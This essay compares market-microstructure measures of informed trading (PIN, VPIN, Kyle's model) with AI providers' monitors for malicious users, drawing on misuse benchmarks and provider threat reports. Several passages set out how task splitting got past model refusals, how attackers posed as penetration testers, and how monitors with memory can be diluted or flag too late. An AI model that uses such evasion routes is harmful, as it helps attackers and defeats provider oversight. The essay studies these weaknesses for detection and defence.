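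Kyle's dealer has some protection even against a single order, because it sets the price after seeing the total of all orders, and a bigger order moves the price further. On average, the price moves halfway to the true value before the insider pays. A provider can also judge a request before answering, but the harm an answer can do depends little on how many requests came before it. For short attacks, the provider depends on a classifier that can recognize a dangerous request without seeing any others.

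The end of a long attack presents a similar problem. In Huddart and colleagues' model, the insider adds no noise to his trades in the last round because exposure can't cost him any future profit. An attacker who is about to get the final answer he needs has equally little reason to protect his account, because he would lose nothing of value if it were closed afterwards.

Deterrence may also fail to stop the most harmful users. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that after Bharara took office, the value of the tips that insiders in his district acted on rose by 20.3% of a standard deviation relative to insiders elsewhere. When the risk went up, people gave up the less profitable trades first. If malicious users respond the same way, the number of attacks will fall proportionally more than the harm they cause, because those who continue will be those with the most to gain.

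## PIN and VPIN: measures of informed trading and the dispute over them

The dealer's models require an estimate of how much trading is informed, which financial economists have tried to obtain from trading records alone. Their best-known measures are PIN, short for "probability of informed trading", and VPIN, a faster version designed for electronic markets. Both are based on the imbalance between purchases and sales, because people who know the same good news will all buy and people who know the same bad news will all sell. Critics found that both measures register busy trading as informed trading. An AI provider that scores users by patterns in their requests is attempting a similar estimate, and its scores could have the same flaw.

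### How PIN works

Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman (1996) introduced PIN in *Liquidity, Information, and Infrequently Traded Stocks*. Their model resembles Glosten and Milgrom's, except that private news arrives on some days and not on others. There are three kinds of day:

- **No private news** (probability 1 − α). Uninformed traders make an average of b purchases and s sales.
- **Good private news** (probability αδ). Informed traders add an average of μ purchases.
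- **Bad private news** (probability α(1 − δ)). Informed traders add an average of μ sales.

The actual numbers vary around these averages according to the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. PIN is the expected share of trades that come from informed traders:

**PIN = αμ/(αμ + b + s)**

A researcher can't see which kind of day it was. The trading record shows only the number of purchases, in which the buyer accepted somebody's ask, and the number of sales, in which the seller accepted a bid. The model gives a day with x purchases and y sales this probability:

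**(1 − α) × P(x; b) × P(y; s) + αδ × P(x; b + μ) × P(y; s) + α(1 − δ) × P(x; b) × P(y; s + μ)**

P(n; r) is the Poisson probability of n events when the average is r. Multiplying the daily probabilities for a year gives the probability of the whole record, and a computer searches for the values of α, δ, μ, b and s that maximize it. The search can stop at values that are not the best, so *A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival* (Duarte, Hu and Young, 2018) runs it from ten starting points and keeps the best result.

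The data that Duarte, Hu and Young (2020) released with the published version of their paper include a thinly traded stock on the New York Stock Exchange in 1993. The parameter estimates for this stock are α = 0.23, δ = 0.61, μ = 10.5, b = 5.5 and s = 5.7. Its PIN is therefore 2.4/(2.4 + 11.2), or about 18%.

The same estimates give the probability that private news arrived on a particular day. On 12 January 1993 the stock had 14 purchases and 12 sales. Those counts are about 90 times as probable on a day with good news as on a day with none, and about 7 times as probable on a day with bad news. The average of these two ratios, weighted by the chances of good and bad news, is a likelihood ratio of 57. The prior odds of news are 0.23 to 0.77, so the posterior odds are 17 to 1, a probability of 94%. The next day the stock had 4 purchases and 12 sales, and the probability was 46%.

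This is odd for a measure built on imbalance, because purchases and sales were almost equal on 12 January, whereas on 13 January there were three times as many sales as purchases. But 12 January was much busier, with 26 trades compared with the model's average of about 11 for a day without news. In the model, only private news can raise the average number of trades, so a very busy day looks like a news day even if its trading is balanced.

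### Why PIN follows trading volume

To find out how common this problem is, Duarte and colleagues estimated the model for an average of 1,060 New York Stock Exchange companies a year from 1993 to 2012.

The problem comes from the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For Exxon Mobil in 2012, the estimated model has an average of 62,269 trades on a day without private news, so the standard deviation is only about 250. About 95% of such days should therefore have between 61,779 and 62,759 trades. In the actual data, 95% of Exxon Mobil's trading days had between 34,960 and 103,778. As a result, the model treats almost any day with more trades than a threshold near the average as certain to have private news, and almost any day with fewer as certain to have none.

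Trading volume changes for many reasons unrelated to private news. Investors disagree about public news, rebalance their portfolios, sell shares for tax reasons and trade on the same days as others to keep costs down. These reasons tend to raise purchases and sales together. In the PIN model, purchases and sales can rise together only by chance, because informed traders add to only one side.

Duarte and colleagues then compared PIN with a deliberately bad rule, under which private news arrives on exactly the days with above-average trading. For the median stock, this rule alone explained 59% of the variation in PIN's daily probabilities. After 2006 it consistently explained more than 70%. Accounting more fully for trading volume raised the 59% to 64%. Including the imbalance between purchases and sales, along with several measures of price changes, added only another 2 percentage points.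 In an earlier draft, *Does the PIN model mis-identify private information*, Duarte, Hu and Young (2017) concluded that PIN identifies private news no better than checking whether trading is above average.

That test concerns the timing of news within a year. Yearly PINs could in principle still be useful for comparing stocks, which is how researchers have mostly used them. PIN's inventors found, for example, that informed trading is less likely in heavily traded stocks. But a yearly PIN is calculated from the same α and μ, and both will be wrong if the model has misclassified busy days as news days.

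### Attempts to repair PIN

Duarte and Young had already proposed a modified model, APIN, in 2009. It allows for days when uninformed traders both buy and sell more than usual. APIN fits the data better than PIN for nearly every stock, but it still has just two levels of uninformed trading and produces less than half of the real variation in purchases and sales. A rule based on trading volume explained 54% of the variation in APIN's daily probabilities.

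Duarte and colleagues recommend two alternatives. Their own GPIN, or generalized PIN, allows any level of uninformed trading. The OWR model, which Odders-White and Ready published in 2008, uses price changes during the day and overnight as well as the imbalance between purchases and sales. Trading volume explains only 4% to 10% of the variation in these models' probabilities. Adding imbalance and price changes raises this to 35% for GPIN and 43% for OWR. That increase is weak evidence in the models' favor, since OWR calculates its probabilities from imbalance and price changes. In a better test, which used 32,944 trades by company insiders whose trading followed no regular yearly pattern, OWR did somewhat better than GPIN.

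The four models can give very different probabilities of private news for the same day. The table shows each model's probability for the thinly traded stock.

| January 1993 | Purchases | Sales | PIN | APIN | GPIN | OWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 7% | 88% |
| 8th | 4 | 10 | 10% | 95% | 0.3% | 72% |
| 12th | 14 | 12 | 94% | 23% | 53% | 97% |
| 13th | 4 | 12 | 46% | 97% | 0.1% | 82% |

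Four days of data on one stock can't show which model is best, but at most one of these columns can be close to right. Some of the disagreement comes from the yearly estimates. Under GPIN's estimates for this stock, all private news is good, so heavy selling counts as evidence that no private news arrived. OWR's estimates imply that private news arrives on 78% of days.

Kyle's model gives a reason to doubt any measure based on imbalance alone. In a single round, the insider always doubles the variance of total order flow, so the order flow would look the same whether the standard deviation of the share's value was $1 or $10. Only the price impact of each order would differ, which may be why a model that also uses prices does better.

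### How VPIN works

PIN needs months of data and a slow numerical search, so it can't warn a dealer about the next hour. VPIN can, because it updates throughout the day. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) presented it in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, and Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) revised it in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*. The calculation has four steps:

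1. Divide trading into *buckets* of equal volume, usually one fiftieth of an average day's trading.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket consisted of purchases and how much of sales.
3. Take the difference between purchases and sales, ignore its sign, and divide it by the size of the bucket.
4. Average the result over the last 50 buckets.

**VPIN = average of |purchases − sales|/bucket size over the last 50 buckets**

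VPIN approximates PIN. In the PIN model, informed traders add an average of αμ trades to one side of the market, out of a total of αμ + b + s. If uninformed purchases and sales roughly cancel, the average imbalance divided by the total is close to PIN.

The difficult step is to separate purchases from sales. The 2011 version splits trading into one-minute *bars* and applies a *tick rule* to each. If the price rose during the minute, everything traded in that minute counts as a purchase, and if the price fell, everything counts as a sale. If the price didn't change, the minute gets the same label as the one before. The 2012 version replaces this with *bulk volume classification*, which divides each minute's trading according to the size of the price change:

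**share counted as purchases = Φ(price change/σ)**

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and σ is the typical size of a one-minute price change.

Suppose a bucket of 10,000 contracts fills at a steady rate over four minutes. The price rises by half of σ in each of three minutes and falls by half of σ in the other. Bulk classification counts 69% of the contracts as purchases in each rising minute and 31% in the falling one. That makes 5,957 purchases and 4,043 sales, an imbalance of 0.19. The tick rule counts 7,500 purchases and 2,500 sales, an imbalance of 0.50. If the previous 49 buckets had an average imbalance of 0.25, VPIN would differ only slightly between the two methods, at 0.249 with bulk classification and 0.255 with the tick rule, because each bucket is only one of the 50 in the average.

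Now suppose that every price change is twice as large, but the same people make the same trades. The bulk shares become 84% and 16%, and the imbalance rises from 0.19 to 0.34. The bulk version of VPIN can therefore rise merely because prices have become more volatile.

### The claim about the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by as much as 998.5 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. The crash is widely thought to have started in E-mini S&P 500 futures, heavily traded contracts that track a leading index of American shares.

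According to Easley and colleagues, VPIN showed orders becoming more toxic in the hours and days before the crash. It was in the top 10% of its past readings by 11:55 a.m. in New York, in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m., and at the highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. López de Prado told Bloomberg that it could have given two hours' warning. Easley and colleagues proposed a financial contract based on VPIN that dealers could use to manage their risks, and suggested that exchanges could use VPIN to halt trading before a crash.

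The finance professors Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko tried to reproduce these results in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They report that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and that it predicted short-term volatility poorly. They also found that most of its predictive power came from a mechanical link with the pace of trading.

The table shows how unusual VPIN was on the day of the crash, using figures from *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013). Times are New York time.

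| Version | Time | Percentile among all readings | Earlier days with a higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick rule (2011) | 1:30 p.m. | 95.3 | 71 (11.7%) |
| Tick rule (2011) | 2:30 p.m. | 98.5 | 26 (4.3%) |
| Bulk (2012) | 1:30 p.m. | 78.7 | 189 (31.2%) |
| Bulk (2012) | 2:30 p.m. | 94.7 | 49 (8.1%) |

VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so high readings occur on more days than their percentiles suggest. The bulk version went above its 99th percentile on about 3% of days, or eight days a year, and above its 90th percentile on about 16% of days. VPIN's inventors once used the 90th percentile as an example of a level at which regulators might halt trading. Similarly, an AI provider's false positive rate can be higher for users than for requests, because each user can send many requests.

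A simpler indicator gave a stronger warning that day. Andersen and Bondarenko divided the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the coming month, by its average over the previous month. At 2 p.m., half an hour before the crash, this ratio was close to its 99th percentile, while the bulk version of VPIN was at about its 80th.

### The mechanical link with volume

The tick-rule version has a flaw that a coin toss can expose. Suppose that instead of looking at prices, a researcher labels each one-minute bar a purchase or a sale at random. Some imbalance will remain by chance, and it will be larger if the bucket contains fewer bars, because fewer bars means less cancellation. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Assessing VPIN Measurement of Order Flow Toxicity Using Perfect Trade Classification*, give the expected imbalance for a bucket with Q equal bars:

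**expected imbalance ≈ √(2/(πQ))**

Buckets fill faster when trading is busy. A fixed bucket of 36,500 E-mini contracts took an average of 22 minutes to fill during regular hours in the quietest month of the data and 4.5 minutes in the busiest. According to the formula, random labels would give a VPIN of about 0.17 in the quiet month and 0.38 in the busy one. So VPIN can more than double with no change in the amount of informed trading.

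The coin-toss version contains no information about who is buying or selling, yet Andersen and Bondarenko found that it predicted volatility better than the tick-rule version did.

### The reply and the answer to it

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), who invented VPIN, first responded in May of that year, when the criticism was still an unpublished draft. In that response, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, they wrote that their critics were attacking "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions they had never drawn. They repeated the charge in their published rejoinder (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2014) and added that independent research, and even some of the critics' own results, supported VPIN.

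The complaint about methodology was that the critics had tested the tick-rule version after its inventors had moved on to bulk classification. The complaint may have been fair about the early draft, but Andersen and Bondarenko answer that they delayed publication to add a substantial section on the bulk version and checked the details with help from the journal's editors. The tick-rule version was also the one behind the original claim about the flash crash.

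The more important disagreement was about what counts as evidence. VPIN's inventors showed that high readings tend to come before high volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko regard this as nearly meaningless by itself, because volatile periods tend to last, so anything that rises with today's volatility will also predict tomorrow's. In their view, VPIN has to predict volatility better than a simple measure of recent volatility does, or at least improve the forecast when added to that measure.

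The independent research included a study by Wu and colleagues (2013) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was a research affiliate. They tried 16,000 combinations of VPIN settings on a range of futures contracts. With suitable settings, volatility was above average 93% of the time after VPIN passed its 99th percentile, a false positive rate of about 7%.

Andersen and Bondarenko ran a similar test on S&P 500 futures but replaced VPIN with the current day's volatility. They did not tune any settings to improve the result.

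| Percentile that current volatility had to pass | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 70th | 10.8% |
| 80th | 3.0% |
| 90th | 1.2% |
| 95th | 0% |

They concede that Wu and colleagues may have had harder contracts to predict, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But a 7% false positive rate means little without the rate an obvious alternative would achieve on the same contracts. Trying 16,000 combinations of settings makes that comparison even more necessary, because the search will favor those that make VPIN behave like a measure of volatility.

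### Errors that predicted volatility

The two sides also disagreed about how to tell purchases from sales. VPIN's inventors argued that labels for individual trades are unreliable in fast markets and that classifying trades in bulk is better. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification*, checked this against E-mini records from February 2006 to March 2011. The records give the best bid and ask immediately before each trade, so the direction of more than 99.95% of trades could be identified.

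The tick rule gave the wrong direction for 11.6% of contracts when applied to individual trades, but many of these errors canceled within a bucket. The error in a bucket's total purchases averaged only 2.3% of its volume, compared with 8.3% for bulk classification with one-minute bars. VPIN's inventors had concluded that bulk classification was more accurate by comparing the tick rule's error rate for single trades with bulk classification's error rate for whole bars. Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko also found the tick rule more accurate, in a 2012 study of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks. The tick rule misclassified 9.2% of trades, compared with 20.3% for the best version of bulk classification.

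With accurate labels, VPIN fell when markets became volatile, the opposite of what its inventors had reported, and its correlation with the VIX was −0.72. The bulk version with one-minute bars had a correlation of 0.21 with the VIX and only 0.06 with the accurately labeled VPIN. Random labels did better, with a correlation of 0.55.

Andersen and Bondarenko then measured how well each indicator predicted the average size of one-minute price changes. The table gives the share of the variation that each explained.

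| Indicator | Next five minutes | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| VPIN with accurate labels | 20% (negative relationship) | 33% (negative relationship) |
| VPIN with bulk classification | 10% | 12% |
| Trading volume | 33% | 48% |
| VIX | 48% | 78% |
| Recent volatility | 61% | 82% |
| Recent volatility and bulk VPIN together | 61% | 82% |

Adding VPIN to recent volatility did not improve predictions of future volatility. In the published version, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2015) conclude that VPIN predicts volatility solely because bulk classification makes systematic errors when volatility rises.

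The accurate version of VPIN fell during the crash because traders were making smaller trades and switching more often between buying and selling, which made each bucket look more balanced. Earlier that day, an average of more than 60 contracts traded in one direction before the direction changed. During and after the crash, the average fell below 30.

VPIN also ignores whether an imbalance is toward buying or selling. It is only 0.04 on a day of steady net selling when sales make up 52% of every bucket, but 0.20 on a day when buckets alternate between 60% purchases and 60% sales and the market has no overall direction. A running total of purchases minus sales showed growing selling pressure from about 1 p.m. on the day of the crash. The running log odds for an AI user are more like this total, because evidence for malice raises them and evidence against it lowers them.

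Some of the critics' results depend on their choice of bucket size. Trading in E-mini contracts more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, so Andersen and Bondarenko let the bucket size grow with volume. With a fixed bucket size, VPIN still peaks on the day of the crash in their data, though only after the crash started. With the adjustment, it peaks on 27 February 2007. They also studied only one contract. Neither side could see who was informed, so a failure to predict volatility doesn't prove that VPIN failed to measure informed trading. Testing that would require data on trades by people known to have had private information.

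### Tests on trades known to be informed

American law supplies some examples. An investor who buys more than 5% of a company's shares and wants to influence its management must file a form called Schedule 13D within ten days. The form lists every trade the investor made in those shares over the previous 60 days. These investors know before other traders do that they are about to push for changes at the company.

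*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, a working paper by Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), draws on 1,725 such filings from 2001 to 2010. The investors' information was valuable. From ten days before the filing to one day after it, the shares rose by about 6% more than the market. On days when the investors traded, they accounted for about a quarter of the volume, and the shares beat the market by an average of 0.62%. On other days in the period, the shares did slightly worse than the market.

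The standard measures were lower when the informed investors were trading, when they should have been higher. PIN was more than 10% lower during the 60 days of buying than in the same period a year earlier. An estimate of Kyle's λ, the price impact of each order, averaged 12.35 on days when the investors traded and 16.85 on days when they didn't. A dealer who relied on either measure would have underestimated the risk of trading with an informed investor.

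Collin-Dufresne and Fos describe a case in which the activist investor Carl Icahn followed the same pattern. In the spring of 2012, his firm bought about 7.5% of Chesapeake Energy over 18 trading days. A common measure of how far prices move per dollar traded was 38% lower on those days than on the other days in the period.

In the published version, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) give two explanations. Activists choose to buy when the market is busy and trading costs are low, and they use limit orders, which wait for someone to accept their price. The use of limit orders lends some support to VPIN's inventors, who had questioned whether identifying who started each trade was the right goal, since an informed trader may be the one waiting. If so, even perfect labels for purchases and sales would miss some informed trading, and PIN would have the same weakness.

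Activists may not be typical informed traders, because their information keeps its value for weeks and they can wait to trade. Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggest that the measures might work better for people who have to trade quickly. But they also cite a study of illegal insider trading by Cornell and Sirri, who used court records to identify insiders who traded ahead of Anheuser-Busch's 1982 bid for the baking company Campbell Taggart. Trading became easier and cheaper while the insiders were active. PIN also tends to be lower before mergers are announced, according to another study they cite.

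In *Informed Trading Intensity*, Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) trained a machine-learning model on a class of trades known to be informed, rather than assuming how informed traders behave. They then used the model to score each stock on each day. The score rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news, when informed trading is likely. They attribute the model's success to how it combines volume and volatility, whose relationship with informed trading is complex and changeable. For instance, high volume might mean something different on a calm day than on a volatile one.

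This is encouraging for an AI provider, which could also train a model on known cases. But a model trained on one class of informed trades may miss informed traders who behave differently. The score's rise before news is a useful check, but it doesn't prove that the score identifies informed traders, because ordinary trading also changes around scheduled events such as earnings reports.

### Checking a suspicion score

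A score for AI users can rise with how active they are, as PIN and VPIN did with trading activity. Suppose a provider ranks users by how many of their requests the classifier flags each day. A programmer who sends 500 harmless requests a day, with 1% flagged, averages five flags a day. A malicious user who sends 20 requests a day, with 3% flagged, averages 0.6, so the programmer ranks far higher.

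Dividing flags by requests fixes this example, but activity can affect a score in less obvious ways. Long conversations give a classifier more text in which to find something suspicious, and people who use AI agents may send many near-identical requests. The provider can adapt the coin-toss test to check for these effects. It keeps every user's requests as they are, replaces the real flags with random ones at the same overall rate, and recalculates the scores. If the scores still separate known malicious users from the rest, at least part of their apparent success comes from how much people use the service.

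The provider can also check whether the score predicts malicious intent better than simple facts about an account, such as its age and the number and subjects of its requests. Andersen and Bondarenko did this for VPIN by comparing it with recent volatility. For security work, comparing malicious users only with penetration testers would show whether the score does more than identify people who write about exploits.

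These tests need known cases that the provider found without using the score being tested. If the score helped to catch the accounts, it will look accurate whatever it measures. The activists in Collin-Dufresne and Fos's study had to disclose their trades by law, so nobody selected them for trading suspiciously. For AI providers, reports from victims, police investigations and warnings from other AI companies are better sources, though these will also miss attackers whom nobody has noticed.

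## How well monitors that remember past requests detect misuse

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely have data on users they know to be malicious, so they test stateful monitors on simulated users. They can then calculate recall and false positive rates, but these rates may not hold on a real service. The companies see real attackers, but their published reports mostly describe the cases they caught and give neither rate.

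### A buffer of suspicious requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that follow a single user, before anyone built the monitor that searches across accounts. The researchers needed questions dangerous enough for leading models to refuse, but two leading models answered more than 99.9% of WMDP, the standard set of questions on hazardous topics in biology and computer security. Brown and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite the questions to make them more dangerous, and kept those that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some on computer security, out of 4,800 candidates.

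Splitting these questions into harmless-looking parts was an effective way around refusals. A simulated attacker correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions by asking GPT-5 directly, and 50.6% by asking it about the parts and using a weak model to combine the answers.

The detection test counted parts of the refused questions as harmful and parts of ordinary WMDP questions as safe. Llama Guard, judging one request at a time, had an AUC of 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. After training on a fifth of the examples, it reached 0.76. Its AUC was higher on jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into answering a forbidden question outright), at 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

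The simplest way to give a classifier a memory is to show it the user's most recent requests. But it can read fewer than 100 at once, so an attacker who sends enough ordinary requests will push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues therefore keep a *buffer* of the requests that look worst, however old they are:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each request for harmfulness.
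2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests and drops the rest.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious request, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the provider refuses everything the user asks from then on.

| Model that makes the judgment | AUC for single requests | AUC for users, with the buffer |
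|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter version | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more from the buffer, probably because it is better at seeing how separate requests fit together. Both models date from 2024, so a current model might gain even more.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 still misses many harmful users when false positives have to be rare. If the scores of harmful and benign users follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 21% of harmful users while wrongly flagging 1% of benign ones. A monitor with an AUC of 0.71 would catch about 6% at the same false positive rate.

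The monitor's *precision*, the share of flagged users who are malicious, depends on how often malicious users send harmful requests. Brown and colleagues mixed different amounts of harmless traffic into the malicious users' histories. The buffer helped, but precision fell for every classifier as the harmful share of those histories shrank. With less evidence against each attacker, a monitor has to use a lower threshold to catch the same number of attackers, so it flags more innocent users.

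Precision also falls when malicious users are rare. With a recall of 21% and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is about 95% if half of all users are malicious, but only about 0.02% (one in 4,800) if one user in 100,000 is.

The buffer has another weakness, similar to PIN's tendency to mistake busy trading for informed trading. At the flag rates in the running example, a benign user fills the buffer with flagged requests after about 3,000 requests, and a malicious user does so after about 1,000. Once both buffers are full, the model can tell the users apart only by the content of their flagged requests, because the monitor has discarded the thousands of ordinary requests that would have counted in the benign user's favor. Brown and colleagues tested histories of 10 to 400 requests, which are too short to show how serious this problem is. A provider could reduce it by giving the model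 the total number of requests from which the 30 were selected.

### Flagging a split task at the right moment

A monitor can have a high AUC and still raise the alarm too late to prevent harm. Researchers usually calculate AUC from the highest score a monitor gives at any point in a conversation. A monitor whose score peaks after an AI agent has emailed somebody's stolen passwords can therefore have the same AUC as one whose score peaks beforehand.

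In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) propose a measure that accounts for timing. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents using tools such as email and web search. For each harmful transcript, they define a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall aim. A monitor succeeds only if its first flag falls inside the window.

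In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

The table shows results for split tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model and a false positive rate of at most 10%. Each of the last two columns uses the permitted threshold that gives it the best result.

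| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without any history | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the full history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Excerpts that another model has picked from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Access to earlier requests raised recall from 78% to at least 93%, which is good evidence that memory helps within a single conversation. But the monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four, and even the one with the best timing flagged only half of the harmful transcripts at the right time. These timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds with hindsight. When they fixed the thresholds in advance on separate transcripts, Gemma's success rate fell by an average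 of 12 percentage points.

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that many were reactions to preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had appeared. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent's reply opened the window for a well-timed flag. After an adjustment for this, it did about as well as the monitor that judged the agent's latest action.

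It is debatable whether an early flag on a malicious user is a mistake. A provider that wants to prevent harm would rather be early than late, and the sequential tests described above are designed to decide as soon as possible. But a monitor that reacts to preparation may also stop honest people who start the same way and go on to do something harmless. A 10% limit on false positives protects those people only if enough of the benign transcripts come from people like them.

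The benchmark also includes 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful task. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. For a provider trying to infer a user's intent, many of them would be correct, since the agent's refusal doesn't change what the user intended. A monitor's error rate therefore depends on whether it is meant to detect harmful intent or harmful actions.

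The difference also matters when the user is innocent. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks had an AUC of 0.52 on these attacks, compared with 0.985 for the monitor that judged the agent's actions with the same history. A provider that recorded every harmful action as evidence against the account holder would blame the victims of these attacks.

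### What providers have caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of task splitting, in an operation against about 30 organizations that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate alone, and the software combined the results across sessions. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses.

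The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded, so the response came too late for those victims.

The case supports looking at more than one request, but it doesn't show that detection required a sophisticated memory. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. A simple count of requests per account might have raised suspicion just as quickly, although legitimate automated agents can also work at that speed.

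In other cases, a monitor would have had to look beyond the individual conversation. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a company that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how it made money.

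Most of the large campaigns that providers have disclosed in 2026 involve distillation. A typical prompt is a normal request for a careful, well-reasoned analysis of some data. Anthropic explained in February that the pattern becomes clear when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic caught one campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

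The September report attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account per day. A monitor with the running example's flag rates would have put each account at even odds of being malicious after about a day. Xiaomi's campaign sent about 400,000 requests through some 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 270 per account. That is too few for a monitor with the same flag rates to reach even odds if it judges each account separately.

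OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. The earliest activity the company observed was in the first week of July, but the campaign could have started earlier and gone undetected.

Distillation is one of the easier kinds of misuse for a monitor with memory to detect, because copying a model takes a very large number of similar requests. It can also leave evidence outside the provider's records. Anthropic checked its suspicions about MiniMax by comparing the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. Someone who needs only five answers for a break-in leaves much less evidence.

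Biological research is harder to judge. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work involved making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, which can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated because the application described civilian researchers but the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of researchers and hid their location. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and it concludes that a provider cannot reliably identify intent in such highly technical fields.

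### What providers have missed

Collections of known cases leave out the attackers who were never caught. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample also leaves out some users Anthropic caught.

About two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. This figure doesn't give a likelihood ratio, because the study has no data on how many legitimate users write similar code, for example to test their own defenses.

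The study also shows that trends in bans are hard to interpret. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that the most dangerous users often asked about an ordinary number and mix of hacking techniques. The espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and stood out because it had built software that chained them together.

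Some misses have become public. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, disclosed one involving the perpetrator of an attack in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's automated system had detected the person's ChatGPT account, and the company banned it in June 2025. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company discovered the perpetrator's second account only after the person's name became public.

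Anthropic's September report contains other examples. A political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and the requests blended in with those of the keys' rightful owners. The operator of the virus research platform returned within days of being banned.

These cases show that misses happen, but not how common they are. Anthropic also looked for misuse by starting from institutions that concerned it instead of from flagged requests. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This kind of search can find users a classifier missed, but only at institutions the provider already suspects.

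### Labels without outcomes

When an AI provider refuses a request or bans a user, it usually doesn't learn what the person would have done, so it loses much of the evidence that could show whether its response was right. By contrast, a currency broker can still see whether a trade was toxic after passing it on to the exchange, because the price remains visible.

Researchers therefore have to find substitutes for outcomes. Brown and colleagues label a request by its origin, so two nearly identical questions about laboratory methods can have opposite labels if one came from a refused question and the other from a question that models answer. This fairly represents the provider's difficulty, since the wording of a request doesn't always reveal its intent. But the labels may also be part of the reason the AUC for single requests is low, and no classifier could correct for that.

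The simulated users are also simpler than real people. The researchers built each history by sampling prompts, so no user pursues a project from start to finish, rephrases a refused question or changes jobs. Real histories contain clusters of related requests, which could help a monitor detect a plan or cause it to count the same evidence several times. The benign users ask only about topics close to the dangerous ones. This makes the test harder than separating attackers from people who ask about unrelated topics such as recipes, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would flag a working biologist.

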